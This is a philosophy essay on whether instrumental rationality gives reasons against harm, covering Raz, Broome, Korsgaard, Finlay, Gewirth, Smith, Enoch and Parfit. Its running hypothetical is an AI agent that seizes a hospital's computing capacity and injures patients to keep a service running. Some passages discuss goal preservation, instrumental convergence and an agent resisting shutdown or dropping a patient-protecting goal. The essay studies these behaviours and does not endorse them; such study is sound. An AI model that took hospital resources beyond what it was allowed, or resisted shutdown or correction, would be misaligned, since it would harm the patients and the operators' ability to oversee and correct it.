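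Broome denies that a reason to achieve an end is always a reason to take any means to it. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz replies that strong reasons against an action do not show that there is no reason for it, and he borrows Schroeder's explanation of why it sounds false to say that we have such weak reasons.

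Even if Raz is right, a reason to be coherent would not favour the hospital plan, because dropping the objective restores coherence just as well as taking the capacity does. The choice would have to depend on other considerations, such as the injuries or the needs of the people who use the service.

Broome later avoided the problem differently. Raz reports that Broome now uses "requirement" for whatever a person, principle or system demands, whether or not anyone has a reason to comply. Rationality might then require coherence the way a grammar requires a verb to agree with its subject. If so, even a narrow-scope requirement is harmless, because the agent can be required to take the capacity without having any reason to. Kolodny has defended narrow-scope requirements while denying that we have reason to comply with them as such.

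### How reasons pass from ends to means

If intending an end does not create reasons for the means, those reasons may come from any reasons for the end. Philosophers say that reasons *transmit* from ends to means. According to Raz's facilitative principle, when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one of the possible plans that would facilitate it.

This principle doesn't depend on what anyone's goals are. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and is indifferent to whether her two-year-old eats. She still has a reason to feed him, and therefore a reason to buy food. Conversely, the AI agent does not acquire a reason to find more capacity just because uptime is its objective. Any reason to find more comes from whatever makes the service worth running.

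A harmful means can also count against the end itself. While the supplier has stock, the patients' injuries count only against the hospital plan, because the agent can keep the service up another way. Once the supplier has sold out, keeping the service up requires injuring patients, so the injuries count against keeping it up. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if reforming the college's policies requires killing the old don who blocks every reform, that is a strong reason against reforming them. We can therefore accept that whoever ought to achieve an end ought to take the necessary means, without concluding that anyone ought to kill the don.

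For Raz, a defeated reason gives no support to the means. Suppose three films, A, B and C, are worth seeing, but you can see only one, and you should see A or B rather than C. You still have a reason to see C, but no reason to buy a ticket for it. Similarly, if the injuries defeat the case for keeping the service up, there is not even a weak reason to take the hospital's capacity. But this argument assumes that the injuries count against something. A transmission principle covers only what follows from the reasons there are, and an error theorist or a desire-based theorist will dispute whether the injuries are among them.

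Transmission principles also need careful limits. Ryan Millsap has shown that if a reason for an end always gives some reason for each necessary means and each sufficient means, there are reasons for everything. Suppose there is a reason to keep the service up. If the service stays up, then it is true that either the service stays up or somebody floods the hospital, so the truth of this "either-or" claim is a necessary condition of keeping the service up. Flooding the hospital is sufficient to make the claim true. If we count these conditions as means, there is a reason to flood the hospital.

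An agent may also have less reason to take the means than to pursue the end. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he must accept the commission to do so. But if he accepts, he probably won't write the review. He may therefore have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it. Similarly, an agent has less reason to acquire capacity that it probably won't use.

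*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that theories deriving instrumental reasons directly from the reasons for the end go wrong when an agent has several permissible options. Suppose an engineer has equally good reason to rescue either of two services, can rescue only one, and decides on the first. Her reasons for rescuing the second are as good as before, so she seems to have just as much reason to start preparing for that rescue. The paper proposes instead that an instrumental reason is a reason to take the means *for the sake of* the end. Raz could reply that once the engineer has bought equipment for the first service, she has better reason to continue with it, but this does not help in the time between deciding and buying, unless the decision itself changes her reasons.

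### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

The "myth" in Raz's title is the idea that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality with its own principles. He accepts that people can be irrational about means, but he thinks that when they are, they have failed to use the same capacity to recognise and respond to reasons that they use everywhere else. People normally believe their goals are worth pursuing, so they also believe they have reason to take the means. The murderer who never buys the poison fails to act on what he mistakenly takes to be a reason to buy it.

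This explanation fits people better than it fits the AI agent. If the agent has no view about whether its service is worth running, neglecting the means does not conflict with any of its beliefs about reasons. Raz's account then gives no obvious ground for calling the agent irrational.

Sylvan says in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that Raz's objections are special cases of a wider doubt about why it should matter that our attitudes fit together, apart from whether we believe and do what we have reason to. Kolodny suggests that the demand for coherence only appears to give us reasons. If someone believes, perhaps falsely, that he has conclusive reason to do something, it will seem to him that he has a reason to do it, and we appeal to this when we call him irrational for not doing it.

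Bratman is more optimistic about coherence. We have limited time to deliberate, so we make plans that help us coordinate with other people and with our later selves. A plan is little use if we never fill in the means. Bratman also argues that incoherence interferes with governing our own lives, which gives us a reason to avoid it if we have reason to govern ourselves. These are good reasons to be a planner, and developers have similar reasons to build agents that plan well. It is harder to show that they give an agent any reason to carry out a particular plan that injures patients. Gauthier faces the same difficulty in moving from a useful disposition to the individual acts it produces.

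The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other explanations of why incoherence seems wrong. Perhaps an incoherent agent always violates some independent requirement of reason. For example, if the injuries count decisively against the hospital plan, the agent may be at fault for still intending to keep the service up, not for refusing the capacity. Or perhaps coherence is a standard of proper functioning, which can apply to an agent that has no reason to meet it.

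The fault may also lie in the agent's beliefs. Suppose that intending to keep the service up involves believing that it will stay up. The agent also believes that the service will stay up only if the agent intends to take the hospital's capacity. If the agent knows that it does not intend to do so, its beliefs are inconsistent. It can fix this by giving up both the intention to keep the service up and the belief that the service will stay up. So even on this account, the agent can be rational without taking the capacity.

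Coherence can bear on harm if the agent has other intentions. Sylvan points out that we do not always reason from an end to a means of promoting it. Someone who intends to respect your privacy will knock before entering your room because, on this occasion, knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in. Leaving the hospital's computers alone may similarly be part of respecting its patients. An agent that intended both to respect the patients and to keep the service up could not coherently keep both intentions once the supplier sold out, but coherence would not determine which one it should give up.

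### An objective the agent cannot drop

So far the agent has been able to give up its objective. Suppose instead that its developer has made this impossible and that, given its evidence, the agent can't avoid believing that it needs the hospital's capacity. Then it can satisfy even the wide-scope requirement only by taking the capacity. If it ought to be coherent, it seems to follow that it ought to take the capacity. The bootstrapping objection would then return, because a developer could create a reason to harm people by making an objective impossible to drop.

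Suppose a man has an incurable compulsion to kill, and he needs poison to do it. If we count the compulsion as an intention, he can be coherent only by buying the poison. It would be absurd to conclude that he has a reason to buy it, and everyone else should hope that he stays incoherent. This is easy to explain if the requirement of coherence gives no one any reasons, because then it gives him no reason to take the only way of satisfying it. Anyone who thinks that we ought to be coherent as such has more to explain. They might say that this "ought" lapses when an agent cannot drop a terrible end, or that the reasons against the killing are much stronger than the reason to be coherent.

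An objective that nobody can change also probably isn't an intention. On Bratman's account, intentions are fairly stable, but we can reconsider them when circumstances change. An objective that would stay the same whatever the agent learned about the patients looks more like a compulsion. If it isn't an intention, the means-end requirement doesn't apply to it. The agent may still take the capacity, since a fixed objective can control what it does whether or not the objective is an intention. The developer could have left the objective open to change, and the danger to patients may have been a reason for her to do so.

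### The timing problem

Much of the literature on AI concerns an agent that could change its objective but would choose not to. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will not choose an action it predicts would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one. In Tarsney's example, an instrumentally rational agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible will, by default, want to prevent anyone from tampering with that goal. Goal preservation is therefore a standard example of instrumental convergence.

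In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent might abandon a goal because it saw that the goal was bad. But people who argue from instrumental convergence usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). Those who accept it cannot assume that a superintelligent agent will be ends-rational, so they have to rely on means-rationality.

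In one of the paper's examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. If she does not press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, and she does nothing to finish the wall. Southan and colleagues argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

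They claim that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They do not say that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. If they are right, an agent that could drop the uptime objective when the supplier sold out would make no instrumental mistake by doing so.

Critics reply that Marian's mistake comes earlier, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal. Southan and colleagues, who call this the delay objection, agree that an agent is normally irrational if she ensures that she will later lack the means to her goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian will not have the goal when the wall stays unpainted, so she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time. The critics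 answer that an agent is means-irrational when she fails to take a necessary means, not when she fails to achieve the goal.

The critics seem right about Marian. When she decides, she intends the end, believes that pressing the button is necessary, and refuses to press it. Both forms of the means-end requirement rule out this combination. But an agent that gave up its goal at once, instead of keeping it for the rest of the day, would never have that combination. The wide-scope requirement would count it as compliant, so the timing argument is more persuasive for immediate abandonment than for a gradual or delayed loss.

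Someone might still object that it is irrational to drop goals for no reason. Bratman thinks that rational planners keep their intentions reasonably stable over time, which is a stronger demand than coherence at each moment. Sergio Tenenbaum has argued that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, an idea that Andreou (2023) examines. But Tenenbaum's idea concerns the pursuit of ends over time, and it may not cover an agent that no longer has the end.

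Other critics say the argument works only for short-sighted agents. An agent that wants the service up for the next minute has no reason to care what its objective will be tomorrow, but one that wants it up all year does, because it will stop maintaining the service if it loses the objective. Let V₀ be the agent's present utility function, Vₜ the one it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present objective, and will usually protect that objective. One that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges the state at each time by the objective it will have then, and would prefer to switch to an objective that is very easy to achieve.

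Southan and colleagues' position does not depend on either formula. They argue that abandoning a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied, not that it satisfies one. An agent could assess the future by its present goal and still treat failures as irrelevant if they happen after it has dropped that goal. A standard expected-utility maximiser, however, counts those failures. With the supplier sold out, taking the hospital's capacity scores 95 by the agent's present objective, while dropping the objective and letting the service fail scores 0. Dropping the objective would therefore go against the agent's own preferences, which the means-end requirement permits but expected utility theory does not.

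Critics also doubt that Southan and colleagues are describing real goals. If an agent doesn't mind whether its goal survives, perhaps it never wanted the outcome. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him willing to murder, because he cares about people not being murdered, not just about acting on whatever goals he has. Southan and colleagues use "terminal goal" more broadly, for anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and argue that a superintelligent agent need not care about its goals the way humans do. Dropping a goal may also reduce a person's well-being, but an AI without well-being would lose nothing.

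This defence narrows the conclusion. Developers might build agents that care about outcomes as Gandhi does, deliberately or because training tends to produce them, and those agents would protect their goals. Southan and colleagues can accept this, since they deny only that instrumental rationality by itself predicts goal preservation in any agent.

An agent with several goals might also have instrumental reasons to give one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation serves one goal, it may not serve an agent's goals as a whole. The same holds for goal preservation. If the operator will shut down any agent that pursues uptime no matter what, an agent that also wants to finish other work might do better to drop the uptime objective.

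The timing argument applies equally to goals that protect people. Suppose a developer gives the agent a second goal of avoiding injury to patients. If abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, the agent could abandon the second goal, keep the uptime goal, and take the hospital's capacity without making an instrumental mistake.

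## The Kantian view that agency itself brings reasons against harm

An agent with two conflicting goals can become coherent by giving up either one, and coherence doesn't determine which. Kantians think an agent needs more than coherence to have goals at all. They are constitutivists, who hold that some norms bind every agent because complying with them is part of being an agent. A norm against harming people may be one of them.

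### Korsgaard's case that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

Most philosophers take it for granted that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and argue only about whether it requires anything else. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks what makes even this requirement binding. Her argument against the Humean answer runs roughly as follows:

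1. A norm guides people, so it must be possible to violate it.
2. If a person's end is just whatever she most wants at the time, she cannot violate the instrumental principle. Whenever she fails to take the means, it turns out that she wanted something else more.
3. So having an end is different from desiring it. A person has an end when she wills it, which commits her to pursuing it even when other desires pull her away.
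4. That commitment can bind her only if something gives her reason to pursue the end, and her desire for it is not enough.
5. So there is a requirement to take the means only if there are also norms for choosing ends.

*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the worry in the second step with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who orders the sun to set only when it is about to set anyway. Similarly, if the AI agent buys from the supplier, an economist who infers preferences from choices will conclude that it cares about something besides uptime. By her method, nothing the agent does could count as a failure to pursue its ends.

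Korsgaard also rejects the rationalist answer, that it is simply a truth of reason that we ought to take the means to our ends. She argues that this answer cannot explain how the principle motivates us, because people could accept it as true and still wonder what it had to do with them.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A would-be murderer who never buys the poison he needs seems irrational even though nothing gives him reason to kill. Korsgaard could reply that he must at least regard the killing as worth doing. But then the argument shows only that an agent must *think* its ends are justified, and an agent could think it is justified in keeping a service running at any cost.

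### From effective action to the moral law

In her more recent work, Korsgaard derives the instrumental principle and the moral law from the same source. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues that Kant was mistaken to think that only the moral law needed a special explanation. He thought a desire for the end could explain why people follow hypothetical imperatives. Wanting to be healthy may cause someone to want to exercise, but they have a reason to exercise only if they will their own health. If they had a duty to stay healthy, they would have that reason even without the desire. The instrumental principle itself, as Hampton also noted, applies to every rational being, whatever that being wants.

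She argues that both principles come from what it is to act, which is to make oneself the cause of something. An agent must take effective means, or it will not cause anything. It must also act on a principle it has chosen for itself, or the effects will not be its own. If that principle held only because of some further law or desire, that law or desire would direct the action instead of the agent. The principle must therefore be a law because of its form, one that could hold for every rational being.

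On this view, the instrumental principle gives an agent a reason to take the means only if both the end and the means are permissible. If it is impermissible to injure patients to keep a service running, the hospital plan's 95% chance of success does not count in its favour at all.

But the argument has a gap, which Korsgaard identifies in Kant. Even if an agent must act on laws it gives itself, a Kantian still has to show that these must be laws for anyone in its circumstances. Even showing this may not be enough to protect the patients. Suppose the AI agent adopts the principle that anyone running a service may take whatever computing capacity it needs, whoever gets hurt. A human engineer could hardly will this as a law for everyone, since she may need a hospital herself. An agent that never falls ill and can defend its own computers might will it without frustrating any of its purposes.

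G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to Korsgaard's earlier work with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, endorses it on reflection, and does terrible things because of it. Korsgaard answered that further reflection would show the Mafioso that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's. The main difficulty for the other arguments from agency is also to show that an agent has to take this step from its own case to everyone's.

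### Finlay's denial that there is an instrumental norm

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay accepts Korsgaard's first step and uses it against her. He says that a command of reason must be possible to violate, and must also be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions.

A norm that told us to take the means to whatever we desire, or else stop desiring it, would be easy to violate but unreasonable. Someone may value world peace and believe the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. She isn't irrational if she refuses to kill anyone and goes on valuing peace. The reasonable version of the norm applies only to what we intend, which in effect makes it the means-end requirement.

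Finlay argues that nobody can violate this version, because to intend an end is to intend to act to bring it about. If a person believes that only one action will bring it about, aiming at the end involves aiming at that action.

One might object that we do not intend everything we knowingly do. For example, someone might turn on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will also startle the fish. She intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish. Finlay replies that intending something makes a person adjust her efforts to achieve it. She would try another lamp if the switch failed, because she believes she needs light to see the kitten, but she would do nothing to wake the fish if they slept through it. So her belief that the light is necessary makes turning it on part of what she is aiming at.

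Finlay then reinterprets the standard examples of irrationality. A smoker who has resolved to quit can smoke one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow. If he has resolved to quit immediately, he abandons that resolution when he lights up. Korsgaard describes a woman who resolves to ride a roller coaster but walks away in terror. Finlay says that by then she no longer intends to ride it. He could likewise say that Broome's man, who sings on the windowsill of a burning hotel, does not intend to live.

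Korsgaard holds that willing an end commits a person to pursuing it on later occasions too. Someone who gave up her ends at every difficulty would have no will distinct from her passing desires, and so would not exist as an agent. Finlay answers that this gives her at most a reason to follow through fairly often, much as people have reason to brush their teeth. He also asks why she may not give up being a self of this kind, as some Buddhist teaching recommends. If she cannot help complying, the principle fails the first test.

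His argument is most persuasive when applied to what someone consciously intends at a single moment. He accepts that a person might overlook a means to something she intends but is not thinking about, but suggests that this is a failure of memory. An AI agent could likewise record a plan and a deadline in its notes and never look at them again. It is unclear whether this would be a failure to act on an intention or only a failure to retrieve one.

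More seriously, the argument covers only necessary means, and neither source of capacity is necessary in the original hospital case. It seems quite possible for an agent to want only uptime, know both probabilities and still choose the supplier's 80%. If so, a norm that requires the more effective means passes the first test. Finlay notes that this might let rationalists avoid his argument and says he would extend his case to cover it, but he doesn't give the extended argument. His reply is therefore incomplete for the principle that would favour the hospital plan.

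If Finlay is right about necessary means, Korsgaard cannot begin her argument for morality with a requirement to take them. On his end-relational account, we can still say what an agent "ought" to do by judging the agent's options relative to some end. A person watching a crime documentary might say that the murderer should have used a gun, without thinking that the murderer was rationally required to use one.

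### Millgram's practical nihilism

Korsgaard concludes that there is an instrumental requirement only if there are norms for choosing ends. Someone who is sure that we must take the means to our ends will infer that such norms exist, but someone who doubts that they exist can infer that nothing requires us to take the means.

Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, explores the thesis that there is no such thing as rationally figuring out what to do. *Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's paper as an argument on two fronts, with instrumentalism between nihilism and more ambitious views of reasons. If instrumentalism is unstable, her argument leads to morality only for those who have already ruled out nihilism.

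Finlay rejects any command of reason but still holds that actions can be right relative to a desire. A thoroughgoing nihilist would see the AI agent's calculation only as a process that ends with the agent taking the hospital's capacity, not as a way of working out what it should do. On this view, there is therefore no reason either to protect the patients or to carry out the efficient plan.

Korsgaard's best reply is that nobody can act as a nihilist. In *How We Can Be Free*, she asks you to imagine that an electronic device in your brain controls your thoughts. You decide to work, then realise the device must have made you decide this. You rebel and go shopping, then realise it must have caused this too. Trying to outguess the device won't help you decide anything, so you have to ignore it and decide as if you were free. Korsgaard concludes that we must regard the principles of practical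 reason as binding on us.

The nihilist can answer that having to deliberate as if something were true does not make it true. The example also depends on the perspective of someone who has a decision to make, so we can learn little from it about a system that selects the highest-scoring plan without regarding itself as deciding anything.

### Gewirth's route from an agent's claims to everyone's rights

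Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tries to derive morality from what every agent must accept about its own actions. His argument is in the first person:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least enough to act for it.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them, and that others ought not to interfere with them. **Critics reject this step.**
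5. I must hold that I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every such agent has the same right, and that I ought not to interfere with theirs.

The AI agent's equivalents of freedom and well-being might be access to computers and not being shut down. If the agent had to claim a right to these, it would also have to grant the patients a right to their lives and health, and it would contradict itself by taking the hospital's capacity.

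Critics reply that needing something is different from having a right to it. A runner who wants to win needs her rivals to be slower, but she doesn't think they ought to slow down. Similarly, an AI agent can try to prevent its operator from shutting it down without thinking the shutdown would be wrong.

Gewirth answers that an agent cannot consistently regard its freedom and well-being as necessary while accepting that others may take them away. But the agent could refuse to think in terms of what others may or may not do, as an error theorist would. Or it could say that others ought not to interfere *from its point of view*, meaning that their interference would be bad for its purposes. In that case, the sixth step shows only that the patients can say the same from their point of view, and the AI agent can agree with them without having any reason to do what they want.

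András Kornai applied Gewirth's argument to machines in *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (2014). He takes artificial general intelligence to have at least a human level of autonomy and of ability to reason about the consequences of its actions. He argues that Gewirth's reasoning would apply to such a system and compel it to behave morally, provided that someone can formally show the reasoning to be conclusive. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller later encoded a version of Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. Their work shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as they formalised them, but not that an agent must accept those premises, which is what the critics dispute.

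If Gewirth's argument worked, greater intelligence would help, since a better reasoner is less likely to overlook a contradiction. But recognising a contradiction does not guarantee that an agent will change its behaviour. An agent that maximises expected uptime does not score lower for claiming a right for itself and denying it to patients. Kornai's hope also fits badly with Korsgaard's first step. If it must be possible to violate a moral norm, an artificial agent could be subject to that norm and still harm people.

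### Smith's route from the standard for agents

Michael Smith begins with the kind of thing an agent is. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, borrows from Judith Thomson the idea that some kinds have their own standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, so the best parasites, as parasites, are the ones that do this most successfully. For Smith, an agent is something that can learn about the world and satisfy its desires in it. He builds on this as follows:

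1. The best agents are those that are best at knowing their world and satisfying their desires.
2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the fullest and has them robustly, so that they would not fail if things were slightly different.
3. What an agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its circumstances.
4. An agent's capacities are fragile if they depend on its happening not to want to deceive or obstruct its later self. So an ideal agent wants to keep these capacities and not to interfere with its own later use of them.
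5. They are also fragile if they depend on other agents happening not to want to interfere. So ideal agents live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. **Critics reject this step.**
6. So every agent that can have normative reasons has a reason to help others and a reason not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants.

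The argument starts from a Humean account of agents but concludes, contrary to Humeans, that an agent can be criticized for lacking certain desires. Smith thinks this theory is better by the Humeans' own standards because it posits nothing beyond natural facts, such as desires and capacities, and makes the ideal agent more robust.

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, adds a third reason, which is to do whatever one wants. When the three reasons conflict, an agent should choose the option whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes is closest to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal. Smith admits that this is vague and suggests that people may need social rules to make it more definite.

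In the hospital case, the patients' injuries count against the plan because they interfere with the patients' ability to act, and the more they interfere, the more they count. Extreme agony may leave someone unable to act at all, while a very faint pain may not interfere with anything. The agent's reason to do what it wants counts in favor of the plan, and perhaps so does a reason to help the people who use the service. It is hard to see how these could outweigh serious injuries if the service runs a game, but if it connects emergency calls, the reason to help might be strong enough to make the case difficult.

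The trouble with the fifth step is that an agent's desire not to interfere protects *other* agents. To be protected itself, the agent needs others to have that desire, or it needs to be too powerful or too isolated for them to interfere. Smith replies that power and isolation are fragile protections, because the agent would be vulnerable in slightly different situations where it was weaker or less isolated. In his ideal world, an agent that lost the desire not to interfere would still use self-control to refrain.

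But that protection depends on everyone else being ideal, which the agent does not control. Power over others might protect a superintelligent agent more reliably than their goodwill. Smith could reply that all agents must be able to meet the standard together, and they cannot all dominate one another. Yet some kinds have standards that not every member can meet. An ideal boxer, for example, beats every other boxer, so two boxers cannot both be ideal. Smith says he has shown only that his conception of an ideal agent improves on the Humean one, not that it is the best.

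### Enoch's shmagency objection

David Enoch argued in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that arguments of this kind would fail even if they showed that nothing counts as an agent unless it has certain aims. Someone could accept this and be content to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks those aims. Even if nobody can play chess without trying to checkmate the opponent, a person has a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess. Likewise, the norms of agency would give us reasons only if we had a reason to be agents, and those norms cannot supply that reason.

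Smith's parasite example shows why this objection is serious. A tapeworm that drains its host efficiently is good by the standard for parasites, but nobody concludes that there is a reason to drain the host. Constitutivists have to explain why the standard for agents is different.

Luca Ferrero and others reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether to resume, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is already exercising agency by deliberating. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something does not justify it. For example, someone who had to play chess for the rest of her life might still have no reason to win.

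Another reply is that it makes no sense to ask for a reason to be an agent. If reasons come from the standards of agency, someone who asks this is rejecting everything that could provide a reason. This reply makes constitutivism consistent, but it will not persuade objectivists such as Parfit and Scanlon. They think that reasons come from elsewhere, so they can ask whether there is reason to be an agent and expect an answer.

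The inescapability reply is much weaker when applied to machines. People may be unable to escape agency by deliberating, but a developer might build a shmagent, a system that was never an agent in the constitutivist's sense. That may be an ordinary design choice, even though the human shmagent is a philosopher's invention. Such a system could model the world, compare plans and break into computers without having any of the aims from which the constitutivist derives a norm against harm.

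### Agent or optimiser

The arguments differ in what they require of an agent. Korsgaard's agents choose the laws they act on as well as their means, whereas the system in the hospital case only compares ways of achieving an objective that somebody gave it. Gewirth's agents regard their purposes as good and have views about how others ought to treat them. A system that scores one outcome 100 and another 0 need not do either.

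Smith's definition of an agent is much less demanding. It includes infants, kangaroos, sharks and perhaps some insects, because their desires and beliefs about means explain what they do. If its objective counts as a desire, the system in the hospital case is probably an agent in this sense. But Smith thinks an agent has normative reasons only if it can at least believe that failing to act on them would leave it open to criticism.

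Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, compares a shark that attacks a swimmer with people who harm others. The shark is not subject to the moral prohibition on harm because it cannot understand that it is harming anyone. A young child may understand that they are harming someone but be unable to grasp that this is wrong. The prohibition applies to such a child, who may have an excuse for breaking it. Adults who understand both things and can control themselves have no such excuse.

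The AI agent correctly predicts that the patients will be harmed. If this amounts to understanding, the agent is more like the child than the shark, especially if it does not grasp wrongness or cannot act against its objective. If it only represents the harm as a number in a model of the hospital, it may be closer to the shark. Tests of machine agency would have to determine which description fits.

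Smith also holds that we have reasons to help, and not to interfere with, every being that can know its world and satisfy its desires, including those that have no moral reasons themselves. So if the system is an agent at all, we might have reason not to obstruct its activity. That reason would not apply to its raid on the hospital, because it covers only activity that does not itself interfere with others.

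If the system is only an optimiser, it resembles a being that Kant describes in a footnote to his late book on religion. That being reasons perfectly about how to get as much as possible of what it wants, but never suspects that there is a moral law. Kant thought such a being was possible. Korsgaard disagrees, because she thinks that whatever makes an agent subject to the instrumental principle also makes it subject to the moral law. She allows, however, that a being's thoughts might follow a rational sequence without being the product of its own rational activity.

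So on her view, an optimiser has no reason to spare the patients, but also none to take the hospital's capacity. Olson draws the same conclusion about people as well as machines. Neither view makes the optimiser safer, since it will still carry out the plan with the higher score.

The operator, however, is an agent on all three accounts. She chooses to keep the service running and uses the system as one of her means. If she knows that it will injure patients and runs it anyway, Korsgaard's condition that both ends and means be permissible applies to her, even if it does not apply to the machine.

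## The view that harm is a reason whatever the agent wants

Kantians try to derive a norm against harm from what agents commit themselves to by acting. Objectivists about reasons, most famously Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, think the patients' suffering counts against the hospital plan without any such derivation.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories with value-based theories, on which our practical reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. He accepts a value-based theory and holds that desires never provide reasons, while Scanlon holds that they rarely if ever do.

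This sounds too strong, since people usually seem to have some reason to do what they want. Parfit replies that most of what we want is worth achieving. Someone who wants to cure a painful disease has a reason to work on a cure, but her reason is the pain the disease causes, and she would still have that reason if she lost interest. Desires can also matter indirectly, since the distress we would feel at not getting something is a reason to pursue it. Parfit and Scanlon treat matters of taste similarly, and say the reason to choose chocolate ice cream is the pleasure of eating it. *Pain for Objectivists* (Sobel 2005) rejects both accounts of taste and concludes that the desire-based account does not yet have a plausible rival.

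On a value-based theory, the strength of a reason depends on how much good the action would do. A developer who raises the agent's value for success from 100 to 1,000 may change what the agent does, but she doesn't change the reasons for and against doing it. The patients' suffering counts just as much against the hospital plan even if the agent's objective doesn't mention patients. The agent can discover by reasoning about means that the plan has a 95% chance of success, but this discovery neither creates nor removes the reason against the plan.

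Parfit also distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational to do, which depends on our beliefs. If a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. When someone knows the relevant facts, this difference disappears. The AI agent knows the relevant facts, so if the suffering outweighs the benefit of a more reliable service, Parfit's view implies that taking the capacity is irrational, whereas Hume would say that the agent had made no mistake.

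### Agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit's main argument against desire-based theories starts from a person's own pain. He calls it the Agony Argument, and Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. We have reasons now to avoid future agony.
2. Desire-based theories cannot account for these reasons, because someone might have no present desire, even after informed deliberation, that avoiding the agony would serve.
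3. So desire-based theories are false.

Many desire-based theorists accept, as Foot once did, that a person without moral concerns has no reason to be moral. It is much harder to accept that a person with no desire to avoid agony has no reason to avoid it.

Parfit's best-known example is a man with future Tuesday indifference, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but cares about pain on other days in the ordinary way. He would choose great agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows how much the agony will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that the greater pain is a reason not to prefer the agony, and that its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compared this attitude to the common habit of caring more about pain that is near,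 but thought that indifference to Tuesdays was more obviously arbitrary.

An AI agent could have the same fault. Suppose a developer gives it a penalty of 1,000 for hurting patients, but a bug sets the penalty to zero on Tuesdays. The agent then harms patients only on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, so they violate no requirement of expected utility theory. A desire-based theorist can say that the developer got something she didn't want, while an objectivist can say that the agent's preferences are themselves mistaken, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the injuries are.

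Parfit's account of pain complicates Street's reply that a coherent version of the man would have to stay indifferent during the operation. Parfit thinks that a sensation is agony only because the person having it intensely dislikes it, so if the man didn't dislike the sensation on Tuesday, he wouldn't be in agony and would have nothing to avoid. To keep the example, we have to suppose that he hates the sensation while it lasts but never wants to be free of it. This is possible on Parfit's account because he distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to be having a sensation one dislikes. We can dislike only what we are feeling now, but we can want things about the future.

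Sobel thinks desire-based theorists can use these dislikes to answer the Agony Argument. Disliking a sensation may be a kind of desire even if it differs from wanting to be rid of the sensation. It would also be an unusually well-informed desire, since people know exactly what their present sensations are like, and Sobel thinks desires ground reasons when they are accurately informed about their objects. He adds that Parfit defines desire-based theories too narrowly, as theories on which only present desires ground reasons. If future dislikes can also ground reasons, the man has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony because he will hate it on Tuesday.

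This is a good defence, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to spare the patients pain. Their dislike of pain gives *them* reasons, and the agent will never feel that pain. Parfit's argument is also limited. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that some of an agent's reasons do not come from its present desires, and an egoist could accept this while denying that a stranger's agony gives him any reason. Parfit needs the further claim that suffering is bad whoever suffers it, so that anyone who can prevent it has a reason to. An objectivist might say that whose pain it is matters no more than which day it falls on. The egoist will answer that the difference between himself and other people is much less arbitrary than the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday.

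### What kind of truth this would be

Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), concedes that irreducibly normative truths would be very unusual, since we could not test them by experiment or explain them by laws of nature. Many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but we can't say what makes suffering bad. Olson rejects such truths because of this sort of strangeness. Parfit thinks that normative concepts are like those of time and necessity, which we also cannot explain in other terms.

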